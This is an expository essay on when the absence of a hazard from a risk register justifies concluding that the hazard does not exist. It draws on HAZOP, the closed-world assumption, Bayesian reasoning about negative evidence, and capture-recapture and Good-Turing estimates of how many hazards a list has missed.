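# Inferring that no hazard exists because none was listed

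## What a list of hazards says and leaves unsaid

A risk assessment usually starts with a list of ways something could cause harm. Engineers, doctors or regulators then ask how likely each one is, how bad it would be and what to do about it. They don't assess harms that nobody listed, and people who read the list may infer that a hazard does not exist because it isn't listed. Whether that inference is sound depends mostly on how the list was made.

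Suppose the owner of a chemical plant asks two teams of engineers, working separately, to find everything that could go wrong. Some hazards appear in both teams' notes and others in only one. A clerk merges the notes and removes the duplicates, which leaves 25 hazards in the plant's register, including a reactor that could overheat, a solvent tank that could catch fire, and a corroded pipe that could leak. The plant manager reads the register, sees a safeguard against each hazard, and concludes that nothing else can go wrong.

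The plant is imaginary, but engineers routinely use this procedure, which they call process hazard analysis. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, counted many thousands of such studies in the United States after 1992, when the federal workplace-safety regulator made them compulsory for plants that handle highly hazardous materials. The best-known method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call the most important tool for process hazard analysis. A HAZOP team divides the plant into sections and asks what would happen if conditions in each one departed from the design, for instance if the pressure rose too high or the flow stopped.

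A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A corroded pipe is a hazard even before an engineer notices the rust. A hazard list is a finite inventory that people use to judge safety, such as a plant's register, a regulator's catalogue of risks, or a fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could together cause it). The silence of a list means only that a given hazard, or any further hazard, does not appear on it.

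### Three conclusions from one register

"Nothing else can go wrong" runs together three claims, and they need different support.

The narrowest inference is that a specific hazard is absent. For example, a manager asks whether the cooling water could freeze, finds no such entry in the register, and decides that it could not. A much broader inference is that no unlisted hazard exists. If that were true, it would settle the question about the cooling water and every similar question. But ruling out specific hazards does not establish the broader claim. The manager could be right about the cooling water and a hundred other possibilities, and the plant could still burn down from a cause the manager never considered.

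The remaining claim is that it is reasonable to act as if no further hazard existed. A manager who suspects that the engineers missed a few things may still have good grounds to start the plant if the site is remote and the fire crew could deal with most surprises. Another manager may be nearly certain that the register is complete but have good grounds to pay for another month of searching because there is a school across the road. There is a similar distinction in legal theory. Tuzet, who writes about argument in trials, holds that absence of evidence can justify conclusions both about what is plausibly true and about what a court should take as true. A court that acquits for lack of proof has drawn the second kind of conclusion, and need not believe that the accused is innocent.

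Work on arguments from ignorance, which reason from a lack of evidence, supports the same conclusion. According to *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*, the usual test of such an argument is whether people would know the claim to be true if it were true, yet some of these arguments are convincing even when they fail that test. Safety engineers have long aimed to bring risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and Baybutt notes that the remaining risk includes accidents that it may not be practicable even to identify. An engineer who follows this rule can therefore sign off a plant without claiming that the register lists every hazard. Part of the justification lies in the resources a search takes and the consequences of being wrong. That part is covered by the theory of how to decide within a deliberately simplified model, which the statistician Leonard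 Savage called a small world.

### Why a hazard is missing from the register

A register does not show why a hazard is missing from it. Baybutt gives ten reasons why a competent study may miss an accident. In most of them, the team considered the hazard and rejected it, considered it but did not examine it, or never considered it.

Rejection is the most informative of these, because the team discussed the hazard and judged it not credible, or not serious enough to matter. Its value as evidence depends on how sound that judgement was, and Baybutt describes pressures that favour dismissal. Teams tend to judge a scenario not credible when no member has experienced it, but they also play down hazards they have lived with for years. Operators who have often seen the temperature exceed its normal limits without consequence may dismiss that scenario, even though a later excursion could set off a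 runaway reaction. A confident member can also persuade the others to reject a hazard.

A register can also omit hazards that the team considered but did not examine. American studies done to satisfy the 1992 rule must cover fires, explosions and toxic releases of the chemicals that the rule names. A team may deliberately leave out falls from ladders, or exposure to a chemical that the rule does not cover. The register then has no entry for ladders, even though the team knows they are dangerous. A reader who does not know the study's scope could think the team had looked for ladder hazards and found none. Shortcuts can also leave gaps. If two process lines look alike, the team may study one and enter a cross-reference for the other, even though only one of them has a relief device to let off excess pressure.

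Other hazards are missing from the list because the team never thought of them. Baybutt gives several examples. A tired team may miss something obvious because it is looking for subtle faults, or may miss the one relevant page in a pile of documents. Its members may know the plant well but know little about an unusual way for metal to fail. Some accidents happen only when several events coincide, perhaps in sections of the plant that the team studied on different days. Primatech (2017), a safety consultancy, reports that the HAZOP standard's definition of a risk source covers things that are dangerous only in combination with others. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 25 items already make 300 pairs. Finally, an accident may involve a phenomenon that no one has yet discovered, which even the most diligent team could not have listed.

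Baybutt based his ten reasons on professional experience rather than a count of missed accidents, and he wrote partly to defend teams against lawyers who treat every missed accident as negligence. This limits what his paper can establish about how common each reason is, but it doesn't weaken the classification. In practice, if teams record the scenarios they rejected and the topics they left out of scope, a later reader can distinguish those omissions from other omissions, though teams can't record scenarios that never occurred to them.

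### Uncertainty, unawareness and the catch-all

Economists and computer scientists would call the team that never considered a hazard unaware of it, and they distinguish unawareness from severe doubt. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) describes an uncertain person as one who can conceive of an event but does not know whether it holds, and an unaware person as one who does not have the event in mind at all. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, compares unawareness with risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can conceive of all the relevant possibilities and assign a probability to each. Under ambiguity, the decision maker can still conceive of them all but finds the probabilities hard to judge. Under unawareness, the decision maker does not have some of the possibilities in mind.

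The difference matters at the plant because the remedies differ. An engineer who wonders whether a relief valve might stick can order a test of the valve, but one who has never heard that a new cleaning agent reacts with the residue in a tank doesn't know there is anything to test or ask an expert about. Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, argue that simple uncertainty is a poor model of ignorance because a large part of ignorance is being unable to describe fully the ways the world might be.

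Schipper observes that a person may know in general that there could be things she is unaware of, but cannot know that she is unaware of a specific thing, because she would have to be thinking of it already. So the engineers can write "we have probably missed something", but they cannot say what they missed.

Many lists include a catch-all entry for this purpose, such as "all other problems". Suppose the engineers add it to the register as line 26. The register now formally covers every accident, since any accident that doesn't belong to one of the 25 named hazards belongs to line 26. But nobody can fit a safeguard to "all other problems" as they would fit a valve to a tank, or look up how often such problems occur. To decide how much weight line 26 deserves, the engineers still have to judge what the register has missed.

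### Completeness and coverage

A list is complete if it omits no hazard relevant to the decision. Researchers who study large databases of facts have made the idea exact. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, compare the database that exists with an ideal one that holds every true statement in the chosen domain. Write L for the set of hazards on the register and H for the set of all relevant hazards at the plant, and assume that every entry on the register is a real hazard. The register is complete when L = H. Its recall is the share of the true total that it contains:

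recall = |L| / |H|

If the plant has 40 relevant hazards, a register that lists 25 of them has a recall of 25/40, or 62.5 per cent. The register is complete only if its recall is 1. The manager can count the listed hazards, L, but can't calculate recall because nobody knows the full set of relevant hazards, H.

H also has to be well defined before anyone can say that a list misses part of it. Razniewski and colleagues point out that no one could write a full list of Albert Einstein's hobbies, because it is unclear whether going for a walk counts as one. Hazards raise the same difficulty. In an example of Baybutt's, a team foresees the rupture of a pipe at ground level and recommends a barrier against vehicles. The barrier would not prevent the smaller rupture that an object dropped from a lift could cause. One could count this as a single hazard with two causes, or as two hazards of which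 the team found one. A list is therefore complete only for a particular decision and level of detail, and a register that is complete enough for siting the plant may lack many hazards that matter to the maintenance crew.

Coverage is the probability that a hazard of a given kind, if it existed, would have been found and listed. Database researchers often use the word to mean recall, but the two can differ because coverage varies from one kind of hazard to another within a single register. The two teams might be almost sure to notice a fire hazard at the solvent tank but very unlikely to notice an unfamiliar chemical reaction.

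People reason about news in the same way. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg notes that a fan who has heard nothing about a star player being traded can reasonably infer that no trade has happened yet. A friend of Goldberg's similarly denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he would have heard about it. He was wrong, because the fall had received little coverage. Someone who knows how likely a real hazard is to be listed can calculate how much its absence from a list should lower their belief in it, but for most hazards people do not know that likelihood.

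### The closed-world assumption

Computer science also has a name for the rule that the manager followed, the closed-world assumption. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) contrasts it with the open-world assumption. When a statement can be neither proved nor disproved from a database, the open-world assumption treats it as unknown, while the closed-world assumption treats it as false. In Reiter's example, a user searches an airline's records, finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, and concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. This convention saves a lot of writing, since the pairs of cities that a flight does not connect far outnumber those that it does. But as Reiter stated explicitly, it presumes total knowledge of the domain.

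Reiter's later paper, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), distinguishes the closed-world assumption from what he called domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. The manager needs the closed-world assumption to conclude from the register that one named hazard, the freezing of the cooling water, cannot happen, and domain closure to conclude that the 25 hazards are all there are.

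The presumption of total knowledge is safe for a flight timetable because the airline decides which flights to run and draws up the timetable from those decisions. Barring a misprint, a flight missing from the timetable is one that nobody scheduled. Razniewski and colleagues name other settings where closed-world reading is reasonable: a company's records of its employees and orders, a university where nobody becomes a student without signing up, and the membership of major sports leagues. In each of these, registration helps to create the fact. But corrosion proceeds at the same rate whether or not an engineer has entered it in a hazard register. The people who compile the register have to find hazards using methods that, according to *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017), "do not guarantee completeness".

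The two cases are easy to confuse because the sentences look so alike. In *Arguing from Ignorance*, Cummings (2020) discusses both a traveller who concludes that a train does not stop in York because the timetable does not list York, and health officials who repeated that there was no evidence that beef was unsafe. Ordinary conversation encourages the confusion. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) discuss a reference letter in which a mathematics teacher writes only that a pupil is punctual and polite. The reader infers that the pupil is weak at mathematics, since the teacher would know of any talent and would have mentioned it. The reader could not infer this if the same letter came from a tutor who hardly knew the pupil. The manager reads the register as if it were the mathematics teacher's letter. That is fair for hazards the engineers understand well. But for any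 hazard they are unaware of, the engineers are in the tutor's position, and neither they nor the manager can tell from the register which hazards those are.

A strict open-world reading would not help either, because no search, however thorough, could then justify the answer "no". There are options in between. Harris and colleagues treat closure as a matter of degree. Someone who has searched the whole house for a red sock can be surer that it is lost than someone who has tried only the drawer and the washing machine. Razniewski and colleagues describe databases in which an editor can declare one part complete and leave the rest open. At the plant, if purchase records show every pressure vessel on the site and the engineers have checked each one for overpressure, they can attach a statement saying so. The manager may then read the register as closed for overpressure in vessels. That statement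 is a separate claim and needs evidence that the 25 entries do not supply.

Several kinds of evidence bear on when such claims are justified, and each answers only part of the question. Probability theory can show how far a blank should shift a belief, given the coverage, but cannot be used to determine the coverage itself. Statistical methods that compare the findings of separate searchers, such as the two teams, can estimate how many hazards both have missed, provided the missed hazards are similar enough to the found ones. Formal models of unawareness can test whether a way of reasoning about unnamed possibilities is coherent, and models of simplified decision problems can show when acting on a short list is defensible, but neither can count the hazards at a real plant. Experiments on judgement show how people treat missing categories, which may differ from how they should treat them.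 Comparisons of expert analyses and official lists with later events come closest to a direct test of real lists, though they catch only omissions that have already led to an event. For frontier AI, the developers' written frameworks show which risks the companies have committed to tracking, while tests and incidents show what particular systems did under particular conditions.

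## When not being listed is evidence of absence

Two numbers determine how far the missing entry for freezing cooling water should lower the plant manager's estimate of that hazard. The prior, p, is the probability the manager gave the hazard before opening the register. The coverage, d, is the probability that a real hazard of this kind gets listed.

Picture 1,000 plants that look alike to the manager, and let p be 10 per cent and d be 80 per cent. The cooling water can freeze at 100 of these plants. Engineers list the hazard at 80 of them and miss it at 20. At the other 900 plants the hazard does not exist, so if nobody lists hazards that aren't there, none of those 900 registers has an entry for it. That makes 920 registers without the entry, and 20 of them belong to plants where the water can freeze. The manager's plant is one of those with a probability of 20/920, or 2.2 per cent. In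 general:

P(hazard exists | not listed) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Here p(1 − d) is the chance that the hazard exists and the engineers missed it, and 1 − p is the chance that it doesn't exist. If coverage is only 20 per cent, the engineers miss the hazard at 80 plants instead of 20. The chance that the unlisted hazard exists is then 80/980, or 8.2 per cent, which is only slightly below the manager's initial 10 per cent.

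The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the chance that the hazard exists divided by the chance that it doesn't. A missing entry multiplies the odds by 1 − d, where d is the coverage. With 80 per cent coverage, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 45. Zero coverage leaves the odds unchanged, and only perfect coverage brings them to zero. If the stakes are high enough that the manager must bring a 10 per cent chance of a hazard below one in a thousand, the search needs coverage above 99.1 per cent.

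Engineers sometimes list hazards that don't exist, and *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the general formula that allows for this. Allowing for it makes little difference here. If teams wrongly listed the freezing hazard at a tenth of the plants without it, the probability that an unlisted hazard exists would be 2.4 per cent instead of 2.2.

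Taken literally, the popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. The economics site Econlib quotes a short proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The prior is a weighted average of the probability after seeing the evidence and the probability after failing to see it, so if an entry would raise the probability of a hazard, a missing entry must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. In the example, 8 per cent of registers list the hazard, and there the probability is 100 per cent. The other 92 per cent don't list it, and there the probability is 2.2 per cent. The weighted average is the original 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives the example of fossils, which form so rarely that a gap in the record is only weak evidence that a species never lived.

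### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long treated the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. Hahn and colleagues begin with one person who argues that ghosts exist because nobody has proven they don't, and another who argues that a drug is safe because no one has found side effects. The ghost argument is hopeless, but the drug argument may be good, provided someone has run proper trials.

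Psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford explain the difference in terms of probability. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) concludes that the textbook cases are weak inductive arguments, with nothing wrong in their form. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) attributes the weakness of the ghost argument to the fact that people already think ghosts are unlikely and doubt that any test could detect one. Some philosophers say that the believer in ghosts has unfairly shifted the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues answer that this only labels the argument as bad. Negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, so a critic still has to explain why it isn't one for ghosts.

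They also compare negative evidence with positive evidence. If the prior is 50 per cent and the test does better than chance overall, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever the test is better at staying negative when the thing is absent than at detecting it when it is present. Many clinical tests are like this, and so is a careful hazard register. Suppose the manager thinks a hazard is as likely to exist as not, coverage is 80 per cent, and the engineers list only real hazards. An entry then makes the hazard certain, while a missing entry still leaves a one in six chance that it exists.

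People seem to reason roughly in this way when someone else supplies the evidence. Oaksford and Hahn found that participants were more convinced by 50 negative tests than by one. In a later experiment, Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58, and those from an unreliable source averaged 3.21. Positive arguments averaged slightly higher than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27). But these participants could see whether a claim came from a research body or from interviews with passers-by. The plant's register has no comparable label, so the manager could weigh its coverage sensibly but still badly misjudge how complete it is.

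The same reasoning applies to missing arguments as well as missing observations. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, use the example of someone who sees no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous. They give a Bayesian justification for treating the lack of an argument for a claim as an argument against it under certain conditions. Millions of people have left fans running, so if doing so were dangerous, a good argument for that would probably have come to light by now. The lack of an argument is much weaker evidence that a machine is safe if it went on sale last week, because there has been little time for any danger to come to light.

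### One missing entry and all the missing entries

Each of these calculations concerns a single named hazard. The register is complete only if the engineers missed no hazards, which is far less likely.

Suppose the number of hazards at the plant follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 30. The true number then usually falls between about 20 and 40. Suppose also that the engineers find each hazard independently with a probability of 80 per cent. The number they miss then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 30 × 0.2 = 6. A Poisson count with mean m is zero with probability e^(−m), so the chance that the register is complete is e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025, or about one in 400.

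The two results are consistent. Suppose there are 300 conceivable hazards, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real, so that 30 are real on average, as before. The engineers list 24 of the real ones on average, which leaves 276 hazards unlisted. Each of those has a 2.2 per cent chance of being real, so about six of them are real on average. The manager can therefore be nearly 98 per cent sure that any one unlisted hazard is not real, and still be almost certain that at least one of the 276 is.

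The search must be nearly perfect before the register is likely to be complete. To have an even chance of a complete register, the engineers would need a 97.7 per cent probability of finding each hazard. To have a 95 per cent chance, they would need 99.8 per cent. In this model the number of hazards found is independent of the number missed, so a register with 30 entries is no more likely to be complete than one with 20.

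The figure of 0.25 per cent depends on the engineers finding each hazard independently. Suppose the manager is equally likely to have hired an excellent team with 95 per cent coverage or a mediocre one with 65 per cent. Average coverage is still 80 per cent and the average number missed is still six, but the chance of a complete register rises to about 11 per cent, almost all of it from the case where the team is excellent. Evidence about a particular team's quality is therefore useful, although even an excellent team's register is probably incomplete.

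### Whether anyone would have noticed

Philosophers reached a similar condition while debating whether suffering is evidence against God. William Rowe argued that some suffering, such as a fawn dying alone in a forest, serves no purpose anyone can see and therefore probably serves none, which would count against the existence of a good and all-powerful God. Stephen Wykstra replied in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (1984) with the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA. According to the full statement in *Eyeballing Evil* (1996), a person may claim on the basis of a situation that something appears to be so only if she can reasonably believe that, if it were not so, the situation would probably look different to her in some way she could detect.

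Piippo (2008) explains that the mistake is nicknamed after no-see-ums, biting insects so small that people can hardly see them. A camper who sees none in the tent has little reason to think that there are none. Wykstra gives the more serious example of a doctor who sees no HIV on a used needle and has learned nothing about whether the needle is safe. The long debate that followed was about whether God's reasons for allowing suffering would be more like a dog in the tent, which a camper would notice, or more like a no-see-um. Rowe could satisfy the condition by showing that people would probably recognise such reasons if there were any.

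CORNEA can undermine an argument without supporting the opposite conclusion. The doctor who can't see a virus has no reason to think that the needle is infected, either. In the formula, coverage is zero here, so the probability stays at p.

Critics object that the condition rules out too much. An engineer who has seen a pump start every morning for ten years has good evidence that it will start tomorrow, yet those ten years might have looked the same if it were going to fail tomorrow. Later versions of CORNEA are closer to probability theory and concern when evidence can strongly support a claim. On that reading, CORNEA applies only to what the missing entry adds to the manager's other reasons for dismissing a hazard. The manager may have good reasons unrelated to the register, such as a climate in which water never freezes, and those belong in the prior.

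A person also needs reason to believe that she would have noticed a hazard, and the manager has less reason than the engineers. The engineers know whether they checked the cooling system in winter conditions, but the manager has only the finished register. Even if coverage is high, the manager has little reason to rely on it unless somebody explains what the engineers checked.

Sanford Goldberg studied this dependence on other people in the book *Relying on Others* and the essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) list his five conditions for beliefs based on not having heard otherwise. The person must rely on a source, the source must cover the subject reliably, and enough time must have passed for it to find and report any news. The source must also not have reported any, and the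 person must be in a position to receive a report if there is one.

A register can fail on any of these. If the engineers finished their study last year and the plant began using a new solvent last week, too little time has passed for anyone to find out what the solvent does to the seals. If the engineers sent an urgent correction to an address that the manager no longer checks, the manager is not receptive, however good the engineers' work was. Pedersen and Kallestrup also discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's requirement that evidence spread beyond whoever first noticed it. If a night operator knows that a valve sticks in damp weather but never tells the engineers, the hazard is missing from the register even though someone at the plant has found it.

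Pedersen and Kallestrup conclude that if someone relies on a source that provides evidence for a claim when, and only when, the claim is true, then a lack of adequate evidence for the claim is itself adequate evidence against it. They only require this match to hold for a high proportion of claims, since no real source is perfect. That allowance is reasonable for everyday news but riskier for hazards, because a source can be right about a high proportion of hazards and still be wrong about nearly all hazards of one kind.

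Historians face the same problem with old documents, and they call the inference an argument from silence. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) discusses the apostle Paul's silence about details of Jesus's life alongside Sherlock Holmes's remark about a dog that did nothing in the night. Holmes could infer that the dog knew the visitor, because it would almost certainly have barked at a stranger. Paul's letters are harder to interpret, because it is much less clear what he would have bothered to write down.

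Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out Timothy McGrew's division of this question into three parts: how likely the author was to notice the event if it happened, how likely he was to record it if he noticed it, and how likely the record was to survive and reach modern historians if he made one. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of coverage, though strictly it is a lower limit, since a report could also have come by another route. Suppose a historian starts at 50 per cent that the event never happened. If each of the three probabilities is 90 per cent, their product is 73 per cent, and silence raises the historian's estimate to 79 per cent. If each is 67 per cent, the product is 30 per cent, and silence raises the estimate to just under 60 per cent.

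A hazard likewise reaches the register only if an engineer notices it, the engineer writes it down instead of dismissing it as not credible, and the clerk keeps it when merging the two teams' notes. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, coverage is 73 per cent, and the probability of a hazard with a prior of 10 per cent falls to 2.9 per cent when the manager finds no entry for it. A manager who asked only whether the engineers would have noticed the hazard would use 90 per cent and get 1.1 per cent.

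An inference from silence is much weaker when it depends on a long chain of sources. Milstead's main case is the Victorian writer Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John because the later historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. This inference needs all three steps to work for Papias and again for Eusebius. Even if each of the six steps has a probability of 60 per cent, the product is below 5 per cent, and the silence is almost no evidence. Hazard lists can have the same structure. An engineer who copies a list from an industry handbook, which an editor compiled from company reports, relies on the silence of both the editor and the companies.

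The historian John Lange, whom Milstead quotes, doubted that anyone could measure such probabilities, since a historical event may be the only one of its type. Milstead's solution is a range from the lowest reasonable probability to the highest. A manager who can say only that coverage is between 20 and 80 per cent can therefore conclude that the freezing hazard has a probability between 2.2 and 8.2 per cent, which is precise enough for some decisions. Statistical methods can narrow the range when several people have searched separately.

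### Familiar and novel hazards

A manager has serious grounds for trusting the register. Competent engineers spent weeks looking for hazards, and if there had been many more, they would have found many more. In the Poisson example, their search cut the expected number of unlisted hazards from 30 to six, and the manager could put a safeguard against each of the 24 they found. The search is good evidence even though it can't prove that no hazard remains. For an ordinary hazard in a part of the plant that the engineers examined closely, a missing entry may be all the evidence the manager needs.

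But the 80 per cent figure is an average, and coverage probably varies with the kind of hazard. Baybutt's reasons for missed accidents suggest that it will be lowest for unfamiliar ones. Suppose that of the 30 hazards expected at the plant, 24 are of familiar kinds, which the engineers find 95 per cent of the time, and six are novel, which they find only 20 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they keep the average at 80 per cent.

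| Kind of hazard | Expected at the plant | Coverage | Expected on the register | Expected to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 24 | 95% | 22.8 | 1.2 |
| Novel | 6 | 20% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| All | 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 |

Novel hazards make up 20 per cent of the hazards at this plant, but only 5 per cent of those on the register and 80 per cent of those missing from it. The register is a biased sample, so a manager who assumes the missing hazards resemble the listed ones will expect the wrong things. The figure of 2.2 per cent is also wrong for both kinds. With a prior of 10 per cent, the probability that an unlisted hazard exists is about 0.6 per cent if it is familiar and 8.2 per cent if it is novel.

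The bias also makes an obvious test of the engineers overstate their coverage. Suppose the manager gives them descriptions of 100 plants that later had accidents, without saying what went wrong, and they identify 95 of the causes. The manager concludes that coverage is 95 per cent, so a register with 24 entries should be missing only about one hazard. The true expected number of missing hazards is six. The estimate is too low because the test used causes that investigators already understood, and those are mostly of the familiar kind.

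A second search by an equally good, independent team would lower the expected number of missing hazards from 6 to 3.9. Nearly all the familiar hazards would then be on the register, and 3.8 of the 3.9 still missing would be novel. A second team with the same training and blind spots as the first would find even fewer of the novel ones. The manager would see weeks of work add only two entries, and might well take this as proof that little was left to find.

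It is fair to question the assumption that the plant has six novel hazards, since it may have none. A register that lists no novel hazards is some evidence of this, but it can't settle the question. If plants like this one have six on average and engineers find a fifth of them, there is a 30 per cent chance that the register lists none. Such a register is therefore only about three times as likely at a plant with no novel hazards as at one where we would expect six. Someone who strongly suspected novel hazards before the search should still suspect them afterwards.

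A better defence is that an unknown cause may have a familiar effect. An unknown reaction in a tank may raise the pressure, and a relief valve fitted for another reason may then release it. Safeguards that work against many causes therefore make an incomplete register less dangerous. They don't make it complete, and like the vehicle barrier in Baybutt's example, they don't work against every cause.

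The objection is therefore much weaker against a conclusion about one familiar hazard than against the conclusion that nothing else can go wrong. The second conclusion also covers hazards no one has thought of, so no one has assigned them a prior for the formula to adjust.

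## Estimating how many hazards a list has missed

The plant manager wants to know how many hazards the engineers missed. Some of the evidence was in the two teams' notes before the clerk merged them into a register of 25 hazards. One team had listed 20 hazards and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. Statisticians can use that overlap to estimate how many hazards neither team found. They have other methods for incident reports and for a series of tests in which nothing failed.

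### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and later checking what share of a second catch is marked. Engineers can estimate the number of hazards the same way. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 hazards, so it seems to find about half of all the hazards. Its 15 hazards should then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 30. The register lists 25, so the teams missed about five.

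Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive the formula for two people who inspect a document for software defects. Let N be the true total, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each inspector finds any given defect. On average the inspectors find N × p₁ and N × p₂ defects, and if they work independently, N × p₁ × p₂ defects are on both lists. Multiplying the first two quantities and dividing by the third leaves N. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the overlap, the estimate is:

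N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

This works only if the teams search independently and if each team is as likely to find one hazard as any other. The plant must also stay the same between the searches, and the clerk must recognise when two teams have described the same hazard in different words.

A shared checklist breaks the first condition because it leads both teams to the same hazards. Suppose the plant has 30 hazards and the checklist raises the overlap from 10 to 14. The register then has 21 entries and the formula gives a total of 21.4, so the manager concludes that the register is almost complete when it is missing nine hazards. If the teams instead divide the plant between them, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

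| Hazards on both lists | Entries on the register | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 14 | 21 | 21.4 | 0.4 |

Even with independent teams, chance could easily move the overlap from 10 to 8, which would double the estimate of missed hazards. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction, which is common, avoids this by adding one to each count before the division and subtracting one at the end, but it can't supply missing information. *Context Engineering* (2026), a preprint on AI-assisted work, applies it to a review in which one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 defects. The corrected total is 12, which implies that no defects were missed, but a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence of that.

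When some hazards are harder to find than others, the formula can underestimate the total even if the teams never speak to each other. In the earlier example, where teams find nearly all the familiar hazards but few of the novel ones, two independent teams would list 24 hazards each and share 21.9 on average. The formula gives a total of 26.3, and the merged register has 26.1 entries, so the manager would estimate that the teams missed 0.2 hazards when they actually missed 3.9.

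Software engineers in Briand's group tested the method on real inspections of requirements documents for satellite ground software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Later stages of development had exposed the documents' defects, so the group could compare each estimate with a known total. They combined the findings of two to six inspectors in every possible way, including all 20 teams of three from a group of six. They had already found that many capture-recapture estimators do well overall but are occasionally wildly wrong, and they asked whether anyone could trust such an estimator in practice. In one example, inspectors found 13 of a document's 15 defects, and at least two inspectors found each of the 13, which would normally suggest that nothing was missing.

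Most of the errors make the estimate too low, which is more dangerous than making it too high. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The plant has two teams, so the manager should treat the estimate of five missed hazards as rough and probably too low.

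In a much larger test, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had AI agents search 20 software projects for bugs, and ran one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times. An average run produced about 2,640 distinct findings, 57 per cent of which also turned up in a second run. Capture-recapture on two such runs gives an estimated total of about 4,600, but the ten runs together produced 7,472.

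The assumption that every finding is equally likely fits poorly even when all ten runs are used. A model with that assumption puts the total at 7,577, which would leave only 105 to find. But the last five runs added 1,783 new findings, more than twice as many as the model implies. A model in which some findings recur in nearly every run and the supply of rare ones never ends fits the data far better. Not all of these findings are real bugs. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84 per cent of those that matched no bug the projects' maintainers had fixed. Since a program has only finitely many bugs, an endless supply of new findings would eventually consist almost entirely of false alarms.

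Paina and colleagues also show that the overlap between two searches depends heavily on who does the second one. A typical run of the model found 57 per cent of what another run found, but only 7.6 per cent of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over 18 months. The maintainers' bugs more often showed only in a particular computing environment or when a person looked at the output. At the plant, a second team of design engineers is like a second run of the same model. Night operators would probably overlap less with the first team and tell the manager more.

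### Good-Turing

Suppose the plant also has a file of 200 incident reports, and 10 types of hazard appear in it exactly once. The chance that the next report shows a type nobody has seen before is about:

f₁ / n = 10 / 200 = 5 per cent

Here f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of reports. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

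The estimate works because each report can be treated as if it had arrived last, after the other 199. For 190 of the reports, the type already appears among the others. The remaining 10 are the only ones of their type, so each would have been a surprise if it had arrived last. If the next report comes from the same process as the first 200, the chance that it will be a surprise should be about 10 in 200.

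The manager can't apply the formula to the register, because the clerk removed the duplicates. All 25 hazards appear once, so the formula gives 100 per cent. The method needs raw reports and a consistent way to sort them into types. If the engineers count a leak at each pump as a separate type, the 10 types seen once might become 30, and the estimate would rise to 15 per cent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem in text, where a sorting program that fails to merge paraphrases inflates the count of types seen once.

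*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the figure as a cautious guide for companies deciding whether to release software, but it is cautious only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true figure averaged 27.7 per cent, yet the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53 per cent of samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee from earlier work, which is weak with so few reports. For 200 reports, it limits the error to 36 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, and reducing that limit to five points takes over 10,000 reports. Typical errors are smaller, since the guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

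Five per cent is a share of future reports, so the manager can't work out from it how many unseen types there are. One fairly common type could account for all of it, or a thousand rare ones. Related methods do estimate the number of types. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how two statisticians used the words that appear only a few times in Shakespeare's works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used in them.

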